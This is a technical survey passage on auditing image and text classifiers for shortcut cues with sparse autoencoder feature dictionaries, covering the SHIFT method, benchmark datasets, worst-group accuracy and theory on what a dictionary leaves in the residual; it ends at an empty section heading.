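# Using learned feature dictionaries to audit classifiers for shortcuts

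## How a shortcut audit works and what a learned dictionary changes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or short biographies into occupations. It learns from labelled examples, and any cue that predicts the label in those examples will lower its training error, even if the cue is not part of what the task is about. Such a cue is called a shortcut. A shortcut audit tries to establish which shortcuts, if any, a trained classifier relies on. Usually the auditor has had to name the suspected shortcuts first. More recently, researchers have tried starting with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns thousands of candidate cues from the classifier's internal numbers. It is not yet clear whether this removes the need to know where to look or only moves that need to another part of the audit.

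Ordinary testing can't rule out a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training data: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Testing on new images from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues add that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". More data can't supply it, so a person has to decide what the task is about.

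### Two shortcuts, one in X-rays and one in biographies

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images,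 partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

The drop in Indiana could have other causes, and the Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves a wide margin of error. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by resampling the training data so that only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the hospital predicted pneumonia better and the network relied on it more, scoring 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

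In the text example, *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, with the sentence that states the occupation removed. Their simplest classifier, whose only input is which words occur, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. To isolate the effect of gender, they deleted first names, swapped the remaining gender words ("he" for "she" and so on) and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with that classifier, and for 12.2% and 4.6% with two others. Swapping gender words doesn't change a person's occupation, so the changed predictions are direct evidence that the classifiers used gender as a shortcut.

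The swap matters because a model can contain information that it does not use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, separates what a representation encodes from what a model relies on. The paper's test for reliance is whether the answer would change if the concept changed. A résumé screener may well represent an applicant's gender and still give the same score to a man and a woman. An auditor who finds gender represented in the screener has therefore found only a possible shortcut, and needs to intervene on the input or the model's internals to learn whether the screener uses it.

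### What a fixed concept list can find

The usual audit begins with a fixed concept list, which the auditor chooses beforehand. For each concept, the auditor collects examples, then either changes the concept in the input or fits a probe (a simple, usually linear, classifier trained on the model's internal activations), and checks whether the output changes with the concept. Each test covers only one concept, so clean results don't rule out shortcuts based on concepts that aren't on the list. The auditor also can't estimate the audit's recall, which is the share of the classifier's shortcuts that the audit finds, because the total number of shortcuts is unknown outside experiments with known shortcuts.

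De-Arteaga and colleagues used a list of words to delete that was sensible but too short. They removed each person's first name and eleven gender words, such as "he", "she", "mrs" and "ms", from the biographies. A classifier could still guess the person's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% or 68.2% accuracy, depending on the type of model, on a sample balanced so that chance was 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and the occupation classifier put more weight on them once the obvious words were removed. The researchers judged that deleting every word that correlates with gender was not feasible.

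The X-ray study involved stranger cues, which an auditor would be unlikely to list beforehand. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department without a single error. They learned why only after looking through the images by hand. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived in an inverted colour scheme with distinctive text on them.

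Testing at a new hospital can expose a failure even if nobody has identified its cause, which is an advantage over checking a list of suspected shortcuts. But some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung and therefore often appear in images with that label. A classifier that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

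### From activations to a dictionary

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the activation is 512 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many interpretability researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, a particular mixture of the 512 numbers, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation extends along that direction.

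Individual neurons, one per coordinate, are the obvious candidates for directions, but they mostly work poorly because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí explain in their overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that this happens because networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. A probe avoids the problem by finding the direction for one concept, but someone must first supply the concept and labelled examples of it, so the audit is again limited to a fixed list of concepts.

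An SAE looks for directions without labels. The description here follows Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who adapted an earlier design from the AI company Anthropic:

1. The encoder takes an activation x, subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies by a matrix and adds a second offset: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). ReLU sets every negative result to zero.
2. The result f is the sparse code. It has many more entries than x has, and on any one input nearly all of them are zero. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one latent, which many papers call a feature.
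3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ. Each vᵢ is a direction of length one that belongs to latent i. The set of all these directions is the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the loss small: L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The second adds up the strengths of the latents and so puts a price on using them. The constant λ sets that price; Marks and colleagues used 0.1.

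Without the sparsity penalty, the network could reconstruct the activation from any mixture of directions, and the directions would mean nothing in particular. The penalty allows only a few directions to combine on each input, in the hope that those that give the lowest loss will correspond to recurring things in the data. Whether they do depends on the data, because the loss has no term for meaning or for the classifier's task.

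Whatever the SAE does not rebuild is the residual, ε(x) = x − x̂, which gives the identity on which audits rest:

x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε(x)

For every SAE, an activation equals the reconstruction plus the residual, because the residual is defined as what the reconstruction leaves out. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 0.5), the offset is zero, and the dictionary has only two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The code that reconstructs the activation best has strengths 2 and 1, which gives a reconstruction of (2, 1, 0) and a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the loss is the residual's length plus λ times the sum of the strengths, or 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. If the third coordinate carried the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, the dictionary would have no direction for it, but the classifier would still receive it in full.

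An SAE's dictionary size is the number of directions it contains. Marks and colleagues used 64 times the activation width, or 32,768 directions for Pythia-70M. Only 12% to 45% of these directions activated at least once on a batch of 512 tokens, depending on the location in the network.

The second is sparsity, which researchers usually report as the average number of latents active on a token. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this average ranged from 3 at the input embedding to 215 at one attention layer.

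The third measure is variance explained, 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Marks and colleagues report values from 83% to 99%. Their text gives the unexplained part as 1–15%, but their table shows 17% for one attention layer. The measure counts all variation equally, whether or not the classifier uses it, so explaining 95% of the variance does not mean that the dictionary contains 95% of the shortcuts.

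### The audit, step by step

The best-known audit of this kind is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced for a classifier of biographies. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, and they left Pythia's weights unchanged.

The auditor gets a dictionary by training an SAE on the model's activations or using a published one. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on about two billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of general text. They trained one for the input embedding and one for each of three places in every layer of the six-layer model.

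**The audit ranks latents by their effect on the classifier.** A latent's effect is the change in some measure m when its strength fᵢ is set to zero. Marks and colleagues took m to be the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Rerunning the model for every latent would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ, which a single backward pass gives for all latents. Because this understates effects in the early layers, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the latent's real value and zero. They then summed the effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged over biographies and kept the latents whose effect exceeded a threshold, which left 67 to read.

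For each remaining latent, the auditor examines the texts or image regions that activate it most strongly. In a language model, the auditor also checks which words change most in probability when the latent is removed. One latent in the biography classifier responded to female-related words in biographies of women and raised the probability of "husband" and "née". Another responded to "RN" and "nurse".

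**Judge relevance.** The auditor decides which latents belong to the task. Marks and colleagues removed the first of those two and kept the second. The auditor cannot decide this from the ranking, because a shortcut that predicts the label well helps the classifier just as a legitimate cue does, and both rank near the top.

**Ablation and retesting.** Ablation sets a latent to zero or to its average. When the latent is set to zero, the classifier receives x − fᵢvᵢ instead of x. The residual stays in place because removing it would damage the model, so any trace of the shortcut in the residual still reaches the classifier. An optional last step retrains the probe on the original data to recover task accuracy. In the biography experiment, the procedure removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender.

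Zeroing latents one at a time can also mislead. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied an SAE to an aircraft image classifier. Blurring the image patches that a latent picked out generally weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random patches did, but ablating single latents did not support treating each one as a causal unit by itself. If a classifier spreads one cue over several latents, zeroing any one of them understates the cue's importance, and ranking latents by their individual effects may leave all of them below the threshold.

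### Where the auditor's choices come back

Marks and colleagues argue that earlier methods for finding fine-grained units require researchers to know what behaviour they are looking for, because these methods need curated data that isolates it. They say SHIFT removes a classifier's sensitivity to unintended signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". They also say that, unlike most other remedies, it needs no extra labelled data that separates the shortcut from the label. Both claims describe the method fairly. Nobody specified gender when training the SAE, but it still learned a latent for female-related words.

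It does not follow that the audit covers every shortcut, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that it does. They list as a limitation that whatever the SAEs fail to capture remains uninterpretable. The auditor no longer writes the list of candidate shortcuts but still decides how it is generated.

- The data. An SAE learns directions that help rebuild the activations it saw in training. Marks and colleagues used the first 128 tokens of random documents, not biographies. An SAE trained on general text has little reason to spend a direction on a cue that is common only in the classifier's own data.
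- The layer. A cue may be easy to isolate in one layer and not in the next. SAEs at every layer reduce this risk at considerable cost. The aircraft study trained one SAE on one layer.
- The dictionary size, and with it the sparsity penalty. Both are settings that somebody picks, and 64 times the width is a convention with no theory of shortcuts behind it.
- The number of latents read. The threshold that left 67 latents could as easily have left 20 or 500. The aircraft study tested eight, which its authors selected by hand.
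- The names. Someone must look at a set of examples and say what they have in common, then say whether that belongs to the task. Fel and colleagues automated this step in an audit of a chest X-ray classifier, and the prompt for judging the latents itself lists what counts as spurious, including drains, borders and text.

The last item comes closest to a fixed concept list, but it is looser because the prompt describes kinds of cue, and the dictionary can turn up an instance that nobody had thought of. Catching a cue outside those kinds, or one that looks medical but is not, depends on the judgement of the person or model reading the examples.

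### The benchmark data sets and worst-group accuracy

To test whether an audit works, researchers need classifiers with known shortcuts. They plant the shortcuts by building data with a false correlation or selecting data that already has one. Studies often use the same four data sets.

Bias in Bios, collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, contains 397,340 English biographies from the web in 28 occupations, with gender inferred from pronouns. Professors are the largest group (118,400) and rappers the smallest (1,406). SAE experiments often use only two of the occupations. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

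In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

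CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with many attributes. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Other papers use the same photographs for different tasks. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, for example, predicts smiling, with blond hair as the shortcut. Results on CelebA are comparable only if the task is the same.

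The ISIC images are close-up photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Some of the benign photographs show brightly coloured patches stuck to the skin beside the lesion, and the malignant ones generally do not, so a classifier can learn that a patch means a harmless lesion. This correlation was already in the collected photographs, whereas the one between bird and background in Waterbirds was constructed.

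A classifier that relies on such cues can still have high average accuracy, because the cues rarely mislead. Auditors therefore split the test data by label and shortcut and report the accuracy of the worst group. The table shows this split for an invented classifier and an invented test set of 1,000 images, with the same 95% match between label and shortcut as Waterbirds.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
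|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Waterbird on water | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 971 | 97.1% |

Average accuracy is 97.1% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. Real classifiers show similar gaps. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. When they trained the network to minimise the loss of its worst group and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. That method requires a group label for every training image, so only someone who has already identified the shortcut can use it.

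Worst-group accuracy also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Sagawa and colleagues form their groups from prior knowledge of the false correlation, so a classifier that does well in all four groups of the table may still rely on a cue that wasn't used to define them, such as the lighting or the sharpness of the pasted outline. The measure can therefore be used to score an audit on a planted shortcut, but not to count the shortcuts nobody planted.

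## What theory says a dictionary can leave out

When nobody knows a classifier's shortcuts, an auditor can still use theory to work out part of what a dictionary has missed. If the classifier's last step is linear, the auditor can calculate exactly how much of each decision bypasses the dictionary. The auditor can also predict from the SAE's training loss which cues the dictionary is likely to leave out.

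### The part of a decision that bypasses the dictionary

Suppose the classifier's last step is linear, as in a probe. It takes the activation x and computes a score, called the logit, as w·x + d, where w holds one weight for each coordinate and d is a constant. A positive logit means one class and a negative logit the other. Since x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε for any SAE, the logit splits in the same way:

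logit = (d + w·b) + Σ fᵢ(w·vᵢ) + w·ε

Each active latent contributes to the logit its strength times the weight the classifier gives its direction. Zeroing latent i changes the logit by exactly −fᵢ(w·vᵢ), so an auditor working at this last layer doesn't need gradients to estimate the effect. The only other part of the logit that depends on the input is w·ε, the residual's contribution.

In the earlier example, the activation is (2, 1, 0.5) and its residual is (0, 0, 0.5). If the classifier's weights are (1, 0, 4) and its constant is zero, the logit is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The residual accounts for less than 5% of the activation's squared length but contributes half of the logit.

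An auditor can compute w·ε for every input and check whether it varies a lot and which class it favours. But this single number adds up the effects of everything the SAE missed, so it doesn't provide a direction or a set of examples for any one cue. Two missed shortcuts that push in opposite directions can cancel out. The auditor can sort the inputs by w·ε and look through the extremes, which is close to what Zech and colleagues had to do with their X-rays.

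The constant can also contain part of a cue's effect, because the SAE learns the offset b. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes an SAE with a single latent, trained on toy activations that contained two independent cues with perpendicular directions, one present on 25% of inputs and the other on 20%. The latent learned the more common cue cleanly, and the offset took on the direction of the other cue with a length of 0.2, the share of inputs on which that cue appeared. If a classifier gave the missing cue a weight of 4, the constant would include 0.8 from that cue on every input. The residual ε would then contribute 3.2 to the logit when the cue was present and −0.8 when it was absent, which averages to zero. An auditor therefore has to look at how w·ε varies across inputs, since its average can be zero even when the classifier relies strongly on the missing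 cue.

### An older score for whether a set of concepts is complete

Researchers were asking how much of a classifier a set of concepts explains before they used SAEs for audits. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score. They measure how strongly each concept's direction is present in an activation and keep only those numbers. A small network, g, then learns to turn the numbers back into an activation, which they feed through the classifier's remaining layers. The score compares the resulting accuracy with the classifier's own:

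completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to recover the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. On a film review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts that the method discovered scored 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy if guessing gets 50%.

Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which the classifier's answer is the XOR of several independent yes-or-no concepts, meaning that it is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can't do better than guess, so the score stays at 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time could miss all of them.

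The logit identity divides up each logit exactly, using the classifier's own weights. The completeness score instead lets g learn any mapping, so a concept can get credit for predicting a cue that isn't in the set. Suppose a bird classifier uses only the background, which matches the bird on 95% of images, and its activations also represent the bird. If the set contains only one concept, the type of bird, g can learn to map "waterbird" to an activation with a water background. This gives 100% accuracy and a score of (1 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 1.11, above the 1 that marks a complete set, even though the set lacks the only cue the classifier uses.

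*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a yes-or-no concept and a two-class prediction, the main term of the score depends only on how common the concept is and on the average prediction with and without it. This term therefore measures association, but an audit for shortcuts has to distinguish association from the classifier's use of the concept.

### Why variance explained doesn't limit the damage

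The classifier multiplies each direction by its own weight, which variance explained ignores. The following invented example has three uncorrelated parts.

| Part of the activation | Variance | Classifier's weight | Variance it adds to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue that belongs to the task | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else | 89.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 18 |

The last column is the variance times the square of the weight. An SAE that rebuilds everything except the shortcut explains 99.5% of the activation's variance but misses 8/18, or 44%, of the logit's variance. If the shortcut's weight were 40 instead of 4, the SAE would miss 99% of the logit's variance and still explain 99.5% of the activation's. Unless variance explained is 100%, it doesn't by itself limit how much of the decision the SAE can miss.

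An auditor who also knows the weights can bound the variance of w·ε. It can't exceed the squared length of w times the variance of the residual, which here is 17 × 0.5 = 8.5. But the same auditor can compute w·ε directly, so the bound is of little practical use.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the directions with the smallest reconstruction error also give the best score on a squared-error version of completeness if, among other conditions, the later layers preserve distances between activations. They call these assumptions "extremely stringent". Trained networks stretch some directions and discard others, so two activations that are close together can lead to very different outputs.

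### Which cues earn a latent

A dictionary has a limited number of directions, and training assigns them to the cues that lower the loss most. The calculation below uses the usual squared reconstruction error and keeps the penalty λ on the latents' strengths. Suppose a cue's direction is perpendicular to every other direction in the dictionary, and the cue appears on a share p of the SAE's training inputs, always at strength a.

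1. If the SAE has no latent for the cue, each input that contains it adds a² to the loss.
2. If the SAE has one and sets it to strength f, that input costs (a − f)² + λf instead.
3. The cost is lowest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4.
4. The latent therefore saves a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)² on each input with the cue, or p(a − λ/2)² on average over all inputs.

If a is below λ/2, the best strength is zero and the latent saves nothing.

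With λ = 1, a rare, strong cue with p = 0.001 and a = 5 lowers the loss by 0.020, and a common, weak cue with p = 0.1 and a = 1 lowers it by 0.025. If the dictionary has one place left, the common cue gets it. This result depends on holding the offset b fixed. When training can also move the offset, the offset carries part of the common cue, and the reduction in loss becomes p((1 − p)a − λ/2)²/(1 − p). That is 0.018 for the common cue and 0.020 for the rare one, so the rare cue gets the place instead. The two cues are nearly tied, and a common cue of strength 1.2 would lower the loss more than the rare one under both formulas.

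The classifier's weight w doesn't appear in either formula. If the classifier gave the rare cue a weight of 4, the cue would move the logit by 20 whenever it appeared, but the SAE would be no more likely to learn a latent for it. The frequency p is measured on the SAE's training data, so a latent for a cue that is a hundred times rarer there than in the classifier's data reduces the SAE's loss by a hundredth as much.

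A larger dictionary captures rarer cues but not faint ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that an extra latent can't lower the loss once every input's residual is shorter than λ/2. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so his λ is half the one used here.) With λ = 1, a cue of strength 0.4 is below that limit, so on its own it never gets a latent at any dictionary size, even if the classifier gives it a weight of 4 and it moves the logit by 1.6. Two such cues that appear together have a combined length of 0.57, which is enough for one latent, but that latent would represent the pair.

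Because the best strength is a − λ/2, the SAE understates every cue it has learned, and the shortfall goes into the residual. Zeroing a cue's latent therefore removes only part of the cue's effect. For example, a shortcut with a = 5 and a weight of 4 adds 20 to the logit, but if λ = 1, zeroing its latent removes only 18. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Dorrell predicted from the training penalty that the typical shortfall along each active latent's direction would be 2.32, and the measured median across latents was 2.38. So w·ε includes both cues the dictionary lacks and remnants of cues it has learned.

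### Cues that always appear together

Suppose two cues with perpendicular directions always appear together, each at strength a. If the SAE uses one latent for each cue, its sparsity penalty is about 2λa. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with strength a√2, rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λa. The single latent gives a lower loss whenever the cues are strong enough for the SAE to use latents for them at all, and it frees a place in the dictionary.

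In the training set of male professors and female nurses, gender always matches occupation. If an SAE learned only from such data, its best dictionary would have one latent for "male professor" and another for "female nurse", so an auditor couldn't remove gender without removing occupation. A better training method wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the data separates the two, just as nothing in Geirhos and colleagues' images of stars and moons separated shape from location.

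Data in which the cues sometimes appear separately can help. The table below uses the 300 images with a waterbird or a water background from the invented test set in the previous section: 250 waterbirds on water, 40 landbirds on water and 10 waterbirds on land. Both cues have strength 5, and λ is 1. The last column adds 300 images from elsewhere, 200 with water but no waterbird and 100 with a waterbird but no water. Each figure is the total loss, so lower is better.

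| Latents in the dictionary | Original 300 images | With 300 more |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 2,613 | 4,038 |
| Merged, water | 2,053 | 4,582 |
| Merged, waterbird | 2,384 | 6,016 |
| Merged, waterbird, water | 1,943 | 3,368 |

If the dictionary has room for only two latents and sees only the original images, the best choice is a merged latent and one for water. The ten waterbirds on land, which are the classifier's worst group, then have no good latent, and most of what distinguishes them goes into the residual. With the added images, two separate latents become the better choice.

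With room for three latents, though, the dictionary does better with the merged one in both columns. The merged latent then fires on the 250 waterbirds on water, while the two separate latents stay off. An auditor who found a clean "water" latent and zeroed it would change nothing on those 250 images. This comparison fixes the offset at zero and allows only these three directions, but real training could also settle on directions in between.

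That is what happens when a dictionary is too narrow. Chanin and colleagues call it feature hedging: a latent for one cue takes on part of another, correlated cue, because rebuilding both cues imperfectly costs less than rebuilding one perfectly and missing the other. In their toy SAE with one latent, they changed how the two cues occurred together:

- When the second cue appeared only with the first, on a fifth of those inputs, the latent pointed mostly along the first cue. Its overlap with the second was about a quarter as large. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help, since the extra component never made the latent fire more often.
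- When the second cue was merely more likely alongside the first, the latent mixed the two at a low penalty (0.001) and learned the first cue cleanly at a higher one (0.1).
- When the cues tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and again a higher penalty made no difference.

When the cues were only correlated, an SAE with one latent per cue learned both correctly. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and found that hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

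Hedging can remove most of a shortcut from the residual while the classifier still uses it. In the earlier example with a total variance of 100, suppose the shortcut correlates with the task cue at 0.9, and the dictionary has a latent that follows the task cue exactly but none for the shortcut. The latent's error-minimising direction then includes some of the shortcut. The residual's share of the logit's variance falls from 44% to 4.5%, and the classifier's weight on the latent rises from 1 to 1.8. The auditor sees a small residual and a latent that tracks the real task, but nearly half of that latent's effect on the logit comes from the shortcut.

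### Nested cues in an optimal dictionary

Dorrell asks a more general question: if training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, what must be true of the dictionary? He assumes nothing about how the data arose. For any two latents i and j, his condition includes the requirement that

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of fⱼ / (average of fⱼ) on inputs where latent i is off

where θ is the angle between their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, cos θ is 0, and latent j must at least once reach its average strength while latent i is off. (The full condition applies to all the latents jointly and is stricter.)

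Cues that form a hierarchy fail this test. His example is "dog" and "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, a "labrador" latent never fires while a "dog" latent is off, so the right-hand side is zero and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents in this form. Instead, it shows either feature splitting, where separate latents for each breed replace the "dog" latent, or feature absorption, where the "dog" latent stays but doesn't fire on labradors, and the "labrador" latent carries the general dog direction as well as its own.

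With either feature splitting or absorption, zeroing a latent can remove less than its name suggests. For example, Marks and colleagues removed a latent for female-related words from their biography classifier. If a larger dictionary also had a latent for "mother", the general latent could fail to activate on that word. Zeroing the general latent would then leave gender information in every biography that mentions a mother. Researchers have measured splitting and absorption in real SAEs, and the theory suggests that both come from the training loss and don't have to reflect anything in the network.

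Dorrell derives a similar condition for cues that have no latent. Such a cue can stay in the residual if, for each existing latent, it varies widely when that latent is off. If the cue appears only when a certain latent is on, an optimal dictionary has to mix the cue's direction into that latent's direction, even if the two are perpendicular.

Where to look for a missing shortcut depends on how the shortcut occurs in the data. An independent cue, such as a scanner mark that appears on sick and healthy patients alike, can sit in the residual, where it would show up in w·ε. A nested cue, which appears only alongside another feature, ends up inside that feature's latent. Suppose the coloured patches in a set of skin photographs appear only beside benign lesions, and the dictionary has a latent for benign lesions but none for patches. The patch direction then becomes part of the "benign" latent,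 which an auditor would have good reason to keep.

Adding latents doesn't lead to a final list of cues. If an input activates two latents, a single latent pointing at that input can rebuild it equally well with a lower penalty. Dorrell notes from earlier work that one latent per training input is therefore an optimal solution when the dictionary is large enough. Inputs on the same ray from the offset can share a latent, and those within λ/2 of the offset need none. When he trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were ever active, one for each arm. Activations in a real network rarely share rays like this, so a very large dictionary would come close to listing the training inputs. It would rebuild them almost perfectly without isolating any cue they share.

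A cue that is present on most inputs splits in another way. Dorrell shows that, at a small penalty, a single varying quantity gets one latent if it sits at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and otherwise gets two latents pointing in opposite directions. Something like image brightness would become a "brighter than usual" latent and a "darker than usual" latent, so zeroing one of them would remove only half of the cue.

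### When the SAE meets data unlike its training data

Dorrell tested the conditions on the published GPT-2 SAE, which has 24,576 latents and was trained on layer 8 activations from English web pages. On that kind of text, he found no violations among 14 million pairs drawn from the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test. This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because a single word where one latent fires strongly without the other can be enough for a pair to pass.

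He then applied the same SAE to activations from other layers. It left 14% of the variance unexplained at its own layer, 47% at layer 6 and 77% at layer 4. The number of violating pairs rose from none at layer 8 to 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Layers 7 and 9 had none, even though the SAE left 30% and 25% of their variance unexplained.

Changing the text had a similar effect. The SAE passed the pairwise test on English Wikipedia and two other large collections of mostly English text but failed it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent behind the failures responds to foreign words in English writing, such as "résumé". On French text it fires almost everywhere, and latents for ordinary grammar fire only when it does. On code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text fires only inside those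 indented stretches.

The residual condition held for French and German text and failed only on code, in the GPT-2 SAE and most clearly in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. The two conditions therefore catch different kinds of mismatch, and Dorrell suggests them as a quick check on whether a dictionary suits the data it is applied to.

An audit with an SAE trained on general data often applies it to data unlike what it was trained on. An auditor who looked at English web pages to name a latent that fires on French would call it "foreign word", which on French text describes nearly every input. Training the SAE on the classifier's own data avoids this problem, but only other data can separate the cues that are confounded there. Training on a mixture of the two is a compromise, but to check that the mixture contains enough examples of one cue without the other, someone has to name the cues, which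 the SAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the results assume

The logit identity holds even if the SAE is badly trained or far too small, but it requires the classifier to read the activation linearly at the layer where the SAE sits. SHIFT, the audit by Marks and colleagues, used SAEs throughout the network, including at layers followed by nonlinear ones. At these earlier layers, an auditor can still replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the output changes. But the effects of single latents and of the residual no longer add up to the logit, because removing one changes the effect of another.

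The variance example also holds for any SAE that misses the shortcut, optimal or not. The variance shares add up only because the cues are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the residual is very different.

The formula for which cues get a latent assumes perpendicular directions, a penalty on strength and an SAE that finds the best code for every input. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input. This removes the λ/2 shortfall, so giving a cue its own latent reduces the loss by about pa², as long as the cue is in the top k. In the example, the reduction is then 0.1 for the common cue and 0.025 for the other, a larger gap than with the penalty. Merging cues still helps, because a merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

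Real SAEs compute each latent's strength in one step, so they don't find the best code for every input. Dorrell points out that this method is guaranteed to match the optimum only in special cases, such as when the directions are perpendicular. A dictionary with 32,768 directions in a 512-dimensional space is far from such a case. A cue that should get a latent according to the formula may therefore not get a clean one, so the theory describes roughly the best case for an audit.

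His own conditions assume the dictionary is at an optimum, and they are necessary but not sufficient. On the original 300 bird images, a dictionary with separate latents for "waterbird" and "water" passes the pairwise test, although a dictionary with a merged latent and a latent for water has a lower loss. So a dictionary that passes the test may not have the lowest loss, and its latents may not match the cues in the data.

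Most of these results also treat each cue as a direction that adds to the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, shows that when these directions overlap, reading along one of them returns the strength of its own cue plus a small share of every other active cue. If a harmless latent's direction overlaps by 0.1 with that of a shortcut with a weight of 4, the classifier appears to give the harmless latent an extra weight of 0.4.

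A cue could also be a curve through activation space, or a relation between two other cues as in the XOR example, rather than a single direction. The SAE might then reconstruct the activation almost perfectly, with w·ε close to zero, but spread the shortcut over many latents, none of which looks like a shortcut on its own. Dorrell considers it still unclear whether neural networks represent information as sums of directions.

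## Experiments with planted shortcuts in text classifiers

In theory, a feature dictionary can capture a shortcut separately, blend it with a legitimate cue, or miss it. To see which happens in a real classifier, researchers plant a known shortcut and check whether an audit can remove it. Most of the evidence for text classifiers comes from the SHIFT experiment on biographies and later work that repeated, simplified or automated it.

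### The SHIFT experiment

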